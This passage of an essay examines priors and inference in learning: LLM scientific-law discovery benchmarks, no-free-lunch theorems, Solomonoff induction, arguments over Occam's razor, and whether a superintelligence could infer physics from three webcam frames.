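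Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) reports that earlier programs of this kind rediscovered textbook laws from tidy data, while newer ones have found previously unknown relationships in real data on subjects such as turbulence and dark matter. This supports a modest version of the defence. But *AI-Newton* (2025) points out that fitting a law to one experiment is different from forming general laws that cover many. Schmidt and Lipson had taken a small step towards general laws with 100 simulated double pendulums of different masses and lengths. A second search found how each coefficient in the energy law depends on the masses and lengths, in less than 30 seconds per coefficient.

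### Deriving a law or recalling it

The pendulum program at least had no access to physics textbooks. A language model has probably been trained on many, so when it produces a famous equation, it may be reproducing it from its training data instead of deriving it from the experimental data.

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two with 239 problems. For 111 of them, they took equations from Feynman's physics lectures and solved them for a different variable, so that the answer had an unfamiliar form. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include the term kA<sup>2</sup>/(1 + βA<sup>4</sup>), where A is a concentration. The team tested three search methods with three language models, allowing 1,000 calls to the model per problem.

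The best combination recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations. Models given a problem's description but no data recovered at most 7.2%. This gap shows that the data helped, but the second figure is low partly because Shojaee and colleagues had already removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without data. A model can also recall the original equation and rearrange it.

The invented terms are a better test. Shojaee and colleagues give 28.1% as the best result on these problems, but that figure is for materials science alone. The best results in chemistry and physics were 11.1% and 9.9%. The best single combination solved about 13.5% across all four subjects, weighted by the number of problems in each.

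Those models are now old. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems from current research. They first gave each model only a description of the variables and asked it for the best published formula. They counted the formula as memorised if at least three of five attempts matched it. All fourteen models had memorised the same 11 formulas, and no model had memorised any of another 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorised the most, at 44.1%.

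In the "parallel" version of each problem, agents had altered the published formula and hidden the result inside a simulator. A model had to choose its own experiments and work out the new law. Recovering only the published form scored 50, and recovering the complete altered law scored 100. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7, while ten of the fourteen models averaged less than 51. GPT-6 must have recovered new structure in some problems, because published forms alone would average at most 50. An average of 50 could mean that a model recovered only the published forms, or that it solved half the problems and failed the rest.

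Even these alterations don't remove prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues wanted them to be scientifically plausible, and one adds a term for the way the ground absorbs earthquake waves over distance. A model with knowledge of seismology could guess that term before running an experiment. As a different precaution, *SciGame* (2026) moves the time window for its source material forward as models' training cutoffs advance. This makes it less likely that the answer was in a model's training data, but the model can still use everything else it learned about the field.

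Huang and colleagues also found that the weaker models proposed laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones. This is a problem for Barta's view that noticing the right hypothesis is most of the work, because these models still had difficulty choosing which law to submit. In the pendulum experiment, a person made that choice by looking at ten equations.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

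A model can also predict data almost perfectly without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, giving it only the planets' positions. On solar systems not in its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

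Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for an equation that described its answers. If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the equation should have been Newton's law, in which force is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>. Instead, the search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

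The comparison was not quite fair, because only the comparison model had the masses. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but the orbit of a planet much lighter than its sun hardly does, so a physicist who saw only the orbits would also have struggled to give the size of the force. The missing masses don't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, though. For any given pair of masses, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

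Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A model trained on the moves of many games often reconstructed a board that was wrong but allowed the same legal next moves. Training had rewarded the model only for continuing the sequence of moves, and it had learned enough about the board to do that.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few general assumptions can change the result. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. On a simpler set of orbits, with one planet around a fixed sun, the transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the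 most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

None of these assumptions refers to gravity, and all of them would suit many other physical systems. But Liu and colleagues tried the restriction to the current and previous positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no others. The restriction rules out hypotheses that depend on a longer history, so a measure of intelligence relative to prior knowledge should count it as part of that knowledge, along with the pendulum program's angles.

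## Why every learner needs a prior

The pendulum program and the transformers trained on orbits both started with assumptions that people had chosen for them. Such assumptions make it harder to credit a learner with intelligence, but every learner needs some. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if a learner considers every possible pattern equally likely, it can't learn anything from the cases it has seen about the ones it hasn't.

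An example with three inputs shows why a learner needs a prior. Suppose A, B and C are each labeled yes or no, so there are 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, possible functions from inputs to labels. You observe that A and B are both yes. Two of the eight functions fit, one that labels C yes and one that labels it no. If all eight were equally likely at the start, these two are equally likely now, so guessing that C matches A and B has a 50% chance of being right, the same as guessing that it differs. Any other labels for A and B would also leave you with a 50% chance.

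Feedback after each prediction doesn't lower the average error over all possible histories. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the mornings before. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history. The average error is therefore 1/2 for every rule, including both "the same as yesterday" and "the opposite of yesterday".

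### The theorems and their assumptions

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version for learning. It makes three assumptions:

- Every possible function from inputs to labels has equal weight in the average.
- Only inputs outside the training data count towards a learner's error.
- Every mistake costs the same.

Any two learning algorithms with the same training data then have the same expected error. With two labels the error is 50%, and with ten labels, such as the digits 0 to 9, it is 90%.

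The assumption about losses is necessary. Wolpert found that some algorithms do better than others if the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the truth. For example, if the labels are 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while always guessing 1 gives an average loss of 0.5. But a learner that always guesses 0.5 does better only by hedging, without learning anything from the data.

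The theorem also covers methods for choosing between learning algorithms. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the data, tests several algorithms on it, and uses the one that predicts best. Anti-cross-validation does the same but uses the one that predicts worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that the two methods do equally well on average, although it's hard to imagine a scientist choosing the second.

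Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search method evaluates one candidate at a time and can use the values it has found to choose the next. If no method evaluates the same candidate twice, and every function again has equal weight, all methods perform equally well on average after any given number of evaluations. For example, if you are looking for a yes and may test two of the three inputs above, then however you choose them, you will find a yes for six of the eight functions.

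Legg's objection that a smooth hill is much easier to search than a lock is compatible with this result, because the average includes every way of scrambling the hill. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if every rearrangement of a function's values among the candidates gives a function that is also in the set. Smooth hills don't meet this condition, because rearranging the heights at random almost always destroys the slope, so Legg was right that climbing is a good method for them. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

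### What the theorems rule out

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept an early criticism that equal weights describe a universe in which learning is impossible, so it isn't surprising that all learners do equally badly there.

Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe is like this, and describes the equal weights as a tool for proving other results. But he argues, correctly, that the real world's lack of uniformity doesn't justify any particular algorithm. To justify an algorithm, you have to show that the weights favour it. For example, if you double the weight of every function that labels A yes, the weights are no longer equal, but after you have seen A and B, the chance that C is yes is still 50%.

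Wolpert also averaged over all possible priors and again found that every algorithm does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only replaces an assumption about functions with one about priors, since someone still has to justify weighting all priors equally. The mathematics supports them, because an equally weighted average of all priors is itself the prior that gives every function equal weight. The second theorem therefore describes the same unlearnable universe as the first.

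They recommend a weaker claim that needs no weights. For every algorithm that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the simplest case, the true function disagrees with the learner's guess on every input the learner hasn't seen. Another algorithm that always guesses this function, whatever the data, will get everything right.

Yudkowsky used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no mind can optimise in all possible universes, and added that the vast majority of these are "maximum-entropy heat baths", with no structure to exploit. Counting short programs shows that almost every possible record of a universe looks like a record of coin tosses. There are fewer than 2<sup>n−20</sup> programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million strings of n bits can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

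But no mind does well in a heat bath, so failing there doesn't make a mind less general than other minds. The weaker claim supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better. For any program that makes predictions, there is a lawful universe that runs a copy of the program and always does the opposite of what it predicts. The description of that universe is only slightly longer than the program, and a different program could predict the universe perfectly. Yudkowsky limits the human domain to processes that are "not too complicated", which probably excludes the universe that does the opposite of what humans predict, because its description would have to include a human brain.

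Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that somebody has chosen. You can then justify the method relative to the model, for example by proving that it will find a hypothesis almost as good as the best one in the set. This lets researchers prove that some methods are better than others without contradicting Wolpert. The prior knowledge comes from the model, which Schmidt and Lipson supplied when they gave their program five operations and a limit of 128 nodes.

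### The universal prior

A learner with a universal prior still has a bias, but nobody has to choose a model for each problem. The prior gives weight to every program that reproduces the data so far. If a program has a length of L bits, it contributes 2<sup>−L</sup>:

M(x) = Σ 2<sup>−L(p)</sup>, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The computer reads each program from left to right, and the sum leaves out programs that only add bits to the end of one that already prints x. M(x) is then the probability that the computer prints x if you choose the bits of its program by tossing a coin, because each L-bit program comes up with probability 2<sup>−L</sup>.

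To predict the next bit, you compare the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. Suppose only three programs reproduce the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. The 10-bit and 13-bit programs print 0 next, and the 12-bit program prints 1. The weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the probability of a 0 is 9/11, or 82%.

Some programs print x and then never print anything else, so the weights for the two continuations can add up to less than M(x). Dividing by their total, as in the example, gives ordinary probabilities. No program can calculate M exactly, because it would have to determine what every program will eventually print. For the same reason, no program can generate a universe that always does the opposite of what the universal prior predicts, since it would have to calculate those predictions.

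### Replacing the equal weights

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) replaced the equal weights in the theorem for learning with the universal prior. Their learner is given a list of 2<sup>n</sup> items with yes-or-no labels and sees all but a fixed number k of the labels. They proved that for large enough n, some algorithm has an expected error below 50%.

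Their proof uses an algorithm that, if every label it has seen is yes, guesses yes for the rest. The function that labels everything yes has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed amount however long the list becomes. A function with an exception among the last k items needs a program that specifies where the exception is, and the probability of any such function shrinks towards zero as the list grows. In all other cases, the algorithm guesses either all yes or all no, whichever has the lower expected error, so it does no worse than chance.

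If the function that always says yes had a probability of one in a thousand, this argument would guarantee an error of about 49.95%, and only after the learner had seen nearly the whole list. Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak".

Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. For a long list of items that is itself easy to describe, and a small share θ of labels chosen at random, the learner's error on the remaining items is at most about:

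2K ÷ (nθ)

Here K is the description length of the true function, and n is now the total number of items. With a 100-bit function and a million items, of which the learner sees 1%, the limit is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. This leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at around 100 to 500 bits each. Including them could raise the limit to about 9%, still much better than guessing.

The training examples have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter describe a list of the sixteen four-bit strings in order, where the label of each string is its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels sees eight zeros. The simplest explanation is probably that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight of the others. With labels chosen at random from the whole list, the learner would probably find the right rule. (Sixteen items are really too few for description lengths to be reliable,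 but the same thing happens with longer lists.)

Lattimore and Hutter call this bias universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. Wolpert replies that they have assumed a particular prior and shown that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. He's right that there is no contradiction, but their second result doesn't assume that simple functions are common. It holds for each function separately, and becomes useless only if K is too large compared with the number of labels the learner has seen. Lattimore and Hutter can therefore claim that their learner succeeds wherever there is enough structure to find, but not that they have shown the world has such structure.

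### Is Occam's razor justified?

Lattimore and Hutter argue against equal weights with the example of the sky. After a thousand years of blue skies, equal weights would make a green sky just as likely tomorrow as a blue one, which goes against all our intuition. But our intuition comes from experience, and experience supports Occam's razor only if we already expect the future to be like the past.

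One attempt to avoid this circle relies only on the fact that probabilities add up to 1. At most 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can each have one in a million or more. If you list infinitely many hypotheses from simplest to most complex, their probabilities must therefore approach zero. Any prior over a set that can be listed this way, called a countable set, must eventually favour simpler hypotheses.

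This is true, but it's too weak to help a learner, because "eventually" can be as late as you like. For example, a prior could make longer hypotheses more probable up to a length of a trillion bits, and only then let the probabilities fall. Nobody would ever write down a hypothesis long enough for the fall to matter. The probabilities would also have to approach zero if you listed the hypotheses in any other order, even one that had nothing to do with simplicity.

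Yudkowsky has often said that there are possible minds with anti-Occamian priors, which consider simpler theories less likely to be true. He also describes anti-Laplacian minds, which expect an event to be less likely to happen again the more often it has happened. Probabilities must add up to 1, so no mind can favor longer hypotheses without limit, but a mind can still favor them throughout the range it will ever consider.

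You also can't refute an anti-Laplacian mind by pointing to its record. Its predictions keep failing in a regular world, but by its own rule this means they are likely to succeed next time. If its predictions kept succeeding, it would have to conclude that they were about to fail. An ordinary learner also trusts its method in a regular world, because the method has worked, and gives up on it in a world where the anti-Laplacian mind's predictions succeed, because the method has failed. A mind's confidence in its own method therefore can't settle which of them is right.

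Under equal weights, the future would be no more predictable even if intelligent life could evolve only in a world with simple regularities. That requirement may explain why the past was regular, but of all the histories that agree with everything up to today, the ones in which the regularities end tomorrow still vastly outnumber the ones in which they continue.

### Kelly's complaint

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to the idea that simplicity can be a sign of truth. He argues that a sign has to vary with what it indicates, but a preference for simplicity stays the same whether the truth is simple or complex. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he compares relying on this preference to reading the temperature from a broken thermometer.

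Kelly considers the usual Bayesian defence of Ockham's razor circular, because it gives simple theories high priors and then concludes that they are more probable. A subtler version starts by giving a simple theory and a complex one equal probabilities. Suppose the simple theory can be true in only one way and the complex theory in 100 ways. Each theory gets 1/2, so each version of the complex theory gets 1/200. If the evidence then rules out all but one of those versions, and fits that version and the simple theory equally well, the simple theory is 100 times as probable. Kelly answers that you could just as reasonably give equal probabilities to the 101 possibilities. Each would then start with 1/101, and the two that survive would be equally probable. The preference for the simple theory therefore comes from the choice to assign equal probabilities to the theories rather than to the possibilities.

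Another defence cites a theorem that short rules usually predict well if they fit the data. Kelly replies that the theorem works because there are few short rules, not because they are short. There are about a million rules of up to 19 bits. A rule that is wrong in more than 1% of cases has less than a 0.99<sup>1,850</sup> chance, or about one in 120 million, of fitting 1,850 random examples. With a million rules, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is under 1%. The same calculation works for any million rules you choose in advance, even if each is a million bits long.

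He also gives a preference for simplicity no credit for leading a learner to the truth eventually, since almost any other prior would too. In his view, this shows only that the preference doesn't permanently keep the learner from the truth, not that it helps.

Kelly criticizes description length for depending on arbitrary choices, including the programming language. In *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) accept that Occam's razor can't be true for every reference machine. They treat it as an instruction to find a machine on which our environment has a short description, rather than as a claim about the world. This is a reasonable way to build a learner, but finding such a machine requires knowledge of the environment, so it doesn't answer Kelly's question about why simplicity should lead to truth.

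### Changing your mind as little as possible

Kelly himself defends the razor on the grounds that it minimises changes of mind on the way to the truth. He compares it to asking for directions in a small town, where a resident tells every lost driver to take the same road to the highway. She doesn't know where any of them live, but a driver who ignores her will probably have to turn around and come back.

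His main example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. You have seen two, and you have to say how many there will be in total. If you follow the razor, you answer "two" and change your answer only if a third appears. If you answer "three" instead and no third particle appears for a long time, you must eventually switch to "two", because otherwise you would never reach the truth if the total is two. If a third particle then appears, you have to return to "three". You have now changed your mind twice, while someone who followed the razor has changed it once.

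This advantage doesn't assume that the truth is simple, but it holds only in the worst case. If the third particle comes quickly, the person who answered "three" never has to change their mind. Someone who knows that machines of this kind usually emit three particles has a good reason to ignore the razor. Kelly doesn't claim that the simplest theory is probably true, so you can't use his argument to decide how much to bet on it.

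His defence does not extend to the universal prior either. He considers the razor a good idea for problems such as choosing how many terms an equation needs, but not for inferring arbitrary computable functions, which is what the universal prior is for. In the particle example, a third particle refutes "two", but no amount of waiting refutes "three", so you can be forced to abandon the larger answer without any observation that contradicts it. By contrast, if two programs each predict an exact sequence of bits and their predictions ever differ, the data will refute one of them at that point, so you change your mind at most once whether you start with the shorter program or the longer one. A learner that prefers short programs therefore needs some other reason to expect that our universe has one.

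## What it costs to rule out other universes

Even if our universe does have a short program, a learner that prefers short programs still has to find it. Barta thought this would be too much work, and his remark in the 2009 thread amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. An untainted Occamian prior gives some weight to every universe that a program can generate.
2. Almost all of the weight belongs to universes other than ours.
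3. The learner has to rule those universes out before it gets to ours.
4. A learner with so much to rule out will be slow.

He concluded that we would rather have a learner whose prior is tilted towards our universe.

The first two steps are true of the universal prior. For example, if the shortest program for our universe has 400 bits (only 50 characters of code), it starts with a weight of 2<sup>−400</sup>. The third step needs a correction, because the learner only has to rule out universes that would lead to different predictions. If two universes differ only in a galaxy that the learner will never see, it can keep both without making any mistakes.

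The fourth step depends on whether a "slow" learner is one that needs a lot of data or one that needs a lot of computation. Barta's argument is weak if he meant data and much stronger if he meant computation.

### The cost in data

Log loss measures how much a learner's ignorance worsens its predictions. At each step, the learner assigns a probability to each possible next bit, and its loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the bit that came next. If that probability was 1/2, the loss is one bit.

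The probabilities multiply from step to step, so the losses add up. A learner that uses the universal prior M therefore has a total loss of −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) on a sequence x. If our universe is deterministic, the program that generates x is one of the programs in the sum for M(x), and it contributes 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is its length. The other programs can only add to this, so:

M(x) ≥ 2<sup>−K</sup>

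total loss = −log<sub>2</sub> M(x) ≤ K

A learner that knew the right program from the start would have no loss, so not knowing it adds at most K bits of loss, however long the sequence is. If some events in the universe are truly random, even a learner that knows the true probabilities has some loss. The universal learner's loss then exceeds that learner's by at most K bits plus a constant, where K is the length of the program that calculates the probabilities.

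In the deterministic 400-bit universe, a learner that always guesses the more probable bit will never make more than 400 mistakes. Each wrong guess means the learner gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which uses up at least one of the 400 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit, or 555 in this case, from a more general formula that it describes as not optimal.

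Solomonoff proved a limit for universes with chance in 1978, fourteen years after he first published the theory. It concerns the squared difference between the learner's probability for each possible next bit and the true probability. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states it, the expected total of these squares over all time satisfies:

Σ (M's probability − true probability)<sup>2</sup> < K ln 2 + a constant

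For K = 400, the limit is about 277, leaving out the constant. If the learner's probabilities for 0 and 1 are each wrong by 0.1, the two squared errors add 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of times it is that far off is at most about 14,000. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity, but adds that it doesn't satisfactorily limit the number of mistakes. Hutter later supplied such a limit. According to *The New AI*, the universal learner's extra loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the unavoidable loss. If there are 100 times as many unavoidable mistakes, the limit on the extra ones rises about tenfold.

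Ruling out other universes takes so little data because each observation removes a large share of those that remain. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that the most you can expect one more bit of data to eliminate is half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 400 bits would reduce 2<sup>400</sup> equally likely universes to one. A learner that removed a quarter with each bit would still need only 964 bits.

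A tilted prior therefore can't save much data. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the general form of the limit on excess loss, which is the logarithm of one over the weight that the prior gives to the truth. If the designers supply 360 of the 400 bits, they raise the weight of our universe to 2<sup>−40</sup>, and the limit falls from 400 bits to 40. The learner gets a one-time saving of 360 bits of loss, which is the size of 15 pixels in an ordinary colour image at 24 bits per pixel.

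But the limit applies only to the learner's total mistakes, not to when they happen. Suppose two universes follow the same laws until the year 3000, when the stars go out in one of them. The learner can't tell them apart using data from before 3000. The total also counts all mistakes equally, so the limit doesn't protect a learner that one wrong prediction could destroy.

### The cost in computation

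All these limits describe an ideal learner that knows what every program will output. A real computer has to run a program to find out whether it fits the data. The formula can remove half the weight in one step, but a computer that handles programs one by one has to check each program to know whether to remove it.

There are 2<sup>400</sup> strings of 400 bits, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations in its entire history. His calculation starts from a theorem in quantum mechanics, which says that a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most 2E/πħ times per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind. Multiplying by the energy of all the matter within the observable universe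 and by the universe's age gives:

operations ≈ ρc<sup>5</sup>t<sup>4</sup> ÷ ħ

Here ρ is the density of matter (about 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of light, and t is the universe's age, which Lloyd rounded to 10<sup>10</sup> years. He ignored small factors, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

If all the matter in the universe had been a computer since the Big Bang, and could test a program in a single operation, it would not have tested every program on the list. A real test takes far more than one operation, since reading 400 bits alone takes hundreds. Lloyd estimated that all the world's computers performed no more than 10<sup>31</sup> operations over two years around 2001, and he was erring on the high side.

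With the 360 bits from the designers, only 2<sup>40</sup> programs remain, about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>. A computer that tests a billion per second would finish in 18 minutes. The same 360 bits that saved 15 pixels of data cut the computation by a factor of 2 × 10<sup>108</sup>.

The gap widens if our universe needs a longer program. One reader of a later essay on Yudkowsky's claim guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte. For a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the data needed rises only twentyfold, to the size of 333 pixels, while the number of programs rises to about 10<sup>2408</sup>.

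Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, used Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold only 10<sup>90</sup> bits. Such a universe has at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, so he argued that a measure of intelligence should use finite environments. He also accepted the view that limited resources are an essential part of what intelligence means. On that view, an intelligent learner that needs 10<sup>120</sup> operations is impossible.

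### Charging for running time

Testing programs in order of length has another problem, which is that some of them never stop. If the third program on the list runs forever, the search never reaches the fourth. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, solved this by sharing out the time. His search works in phases:

1. In phase i, take every program of up to i bits.
2. Run each program of length L for 2<sup>i−L</sup> steps, so that a program one bit longer gets half as much time.
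3. Check whether any output fits the data. If none does, start phase i + 1.

The weights 2<sup>−L</sup> of all the programs add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2<sup>i</sup> steps. If a program of length L needs t steps to produce an output that fits, and checking is quick, the whole search takes at most about 4 × 2<sup>L</sup> × t steps. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, before a 10-bit program that runs for a billion steps, which finishes in phase 40.

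Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior applies the same idea to belief. Among programs of the same length, one that takes twice as long gets half the weight. A program that needs a million times as many steps as another therefore gets a millionth of the weight, a penalty of about 20 bits.

A speed prior makes the learner easier to approximate, but it is biased against universes like ours. Lloyd also interprets his figure as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe. A program that runs our universe from the beginning would then lose about 399 bits of weight for its running time, roughly what it loses for its length in the 400-bit example. The learner would prefer an approximation that runs faster. This preference is sensible for making predictions, and engineers use Newton's laws for the same reason, but it's a poor guide to the true laws.

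The running time of Levin's search still contains the factor 2<sup>L</sup>, so it doesn't make a 400-bit universe any easier to find by trial. But a program can also work out the laws from the data. If such a program were 60 bits long and took a billion steps, Levin's search would find it within about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> steps, well below Lloyd's figure for the computers of 2001. Nobody knows whether a program that short exists.

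A learner can also avoid trying everything if partial theories are useful. Suppose the 400 bits are ten pieces of 40 bits each, and each correct piece improves the learner's predictions by itself. The learner can then find the pieces one at a time, in ten searches through 2<sup>40</sup> candidates. At a billion per second, that takes about three hours. If the pieces work only when all ten are in place, the learner has to search through 2<sup>400</sup> candidates. The first case is like Legg's smooth hill, and the second is like the lock with the 80-bit key. The history of physics suggests that our universe is at least partly like the hill, because Kepler's ellipses were useful before Newton explained them, and Newton's law was useful before Einstein corrected it.

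So the fourth step in Barta's argument holds for a learner that searches blindly. For a better learner, the computation needed to rule out other universes depends on how well partial theories of our universe predict. A tilt helps less if the learner would have found the same knowledge in stages with little computation.

### Can a learner skip the steps?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that no learner can avoid most of this work. It distinguishes what data implies from what a learner can work out. A map and a list of cities determine the shortest route through all of them, but the author says that finding it exactly for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe will last. Even assuming that three images of an apple determine the theory of gravity, the author doubts that any superintelligence would infer it from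 them. Each conclusion has to build on earlier ones, and the only way to skip steps is to reuse knowledge from somewhere else. The author considers a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge to be mathematically impossible.

The example of the cities supports the other side. Checking every route would take far too long, but mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points by ruling out huge groups of routes at once. Most computer scientists believe that no method is fast for every arrangement of cities, but this belief is about the worst case, and our universe need not be a worst case.

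The computer scientist admits that hard problems like this one don't prove that learning has the same limits, and that discovering gravity might take only a modest number of steps. The argument shows that there is some minimum number of steps, but not that it is large. Yudkowsky had already argued in *That Alien Message* that a limit can exist without being restrictive. He wrote that the power of a supernova is bounded too, but that he wouldn't advise anyone to face one in a flame-retardant suit. A reader of the computer scientist's essay made the same point, noting that a given processor can only multiply so fast, but that the reader wouldn't back the whole of human civilisation against a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, at multiplication.

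Other readers offered ways to go faster:

- One suggested keeping millions of hypotheses in memory, where a scientist keeps a few. The author answered that somebody still has to construct each of them, one step at a time.
- One pointed to AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess or Go and quickly taught itself to play better than any human. The author replied that playing millions of games against itself counts as a lot of processing.
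- One argued that gradient descent on a large neural network tests a vast number of small circuits together, because the circuits share parts, and so is much faster than testing programs singly. Another reader objected that such a network has a fixed size, so there are simple rules it can't learn, whereas Solomonoff's method covers every program.

AlphaZero did have to do a lot of work, but far less than a search through all possible games. The network is a good reply for the same reason. Neither example shows that a learner can work out the laws of physics from a blank prior, since AlphaZero was given the rules of its games and researchers chose the network's design.

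The author also argues that built-in knowledge only moves the work elsewhere, because something had to find that knowledge. That is true, but the work needs doing only once. A reader noted that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much knowledge people can inherit through it. But a gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so a tilt of 360 bits fits easily, and every newborn inherits it without repeating the evolution that produced it.

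### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity and the webcam is a good test of the difference between data and computation. He said that after three frames a superintelligence might still rank general relativity behind Newtonian mechanics, but that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Pixels are evidence for a theory only if other theories predict different pixels, so the number of bits in an image doesn't measure how much evidence it provides. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames have 22 million. That is 55,000 times the 400 bits in the example, which makes the claim look modest, but Yudkowsky himself notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. titotal, a computational physicist who wrote a long rebuttal of the claim in 2023,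 gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with the lens cap on, from which you would learn no more than from a Game Boy camera.

The apple's height in a frame can take 480 values, so one height gives at most 8.9 bits of information, and three give at most about 27. (A learner that measured fractions of a pixel could get a few more.) Three heights can't test whether the acceleration is constant, because some combination of starting height, starting speed and constant acceleration will fit any three exactly. The fourth frame is the first that could show that the acceleration isn't constant.

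titotal accepts that if the apple turns slightly between frames, a learner could also work out that it is a solid three-dimensional object, because markings disappear at one edge, new ones appear at the other, and those near the middle move furthest.

However, the frames contain practically no evidence about whether Newton or Einstein was right. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion for something as slow as a falling apple. Over a fall of one metre, that difference is about a nanometre, while each row of pixels covers about two millimetres. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, so the learner gets almost zero bits of evidence and the odds between the theories barely change from the prior.

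The claim therefore depends on what it means to consider a theory. Suppose that general relativity takes 20 bits more to describe than Newton's law. Its odds against Newton's law then start at about one to a million, and the frames don't change them. A learner that keeps only its thousand most probable theories will probably have dropped general relativity, while one that keeps a billion may still have it. A learner can consider a theory if it has enough memory and computation, but it needs evidence to believe it. An ideal learner with a universal prior gives some probability to every computable theory before it sees anything, so the claim is true for that learner even without any frames. titotal similarly points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations of gravity without having deduced them.

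The figure of 20 bits is invented, and the real difference could be smaller. In a comment on titotal's essay, a reader argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. Newton's theory seems simpler to us partly because we treat flat space as needing no description. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. The reader answered that ease of simulation is a matter for a speed prior, and that a theory can be simple to state but very hard to compute. titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but said a learner with three frames lacks that knowledge. The reader, who declined to defend the three-frame claim, was right about simulation, but titotal was right that the case for general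 relativity depended on Einstein's other knowledge.

titotal also doubts that the learner would get as far as Newton. A webcam shows apples accelerating downwards, not towards each other. The attraction between two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, is about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons. In ten seconds it would move each of them by about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. (titotal's own figure for the movement is about ten times smaller, which only strengthens the point.) The learner could explain the fall just as well with a ground that pulls on everything equally, or with a camera on an accelerating spaceship.

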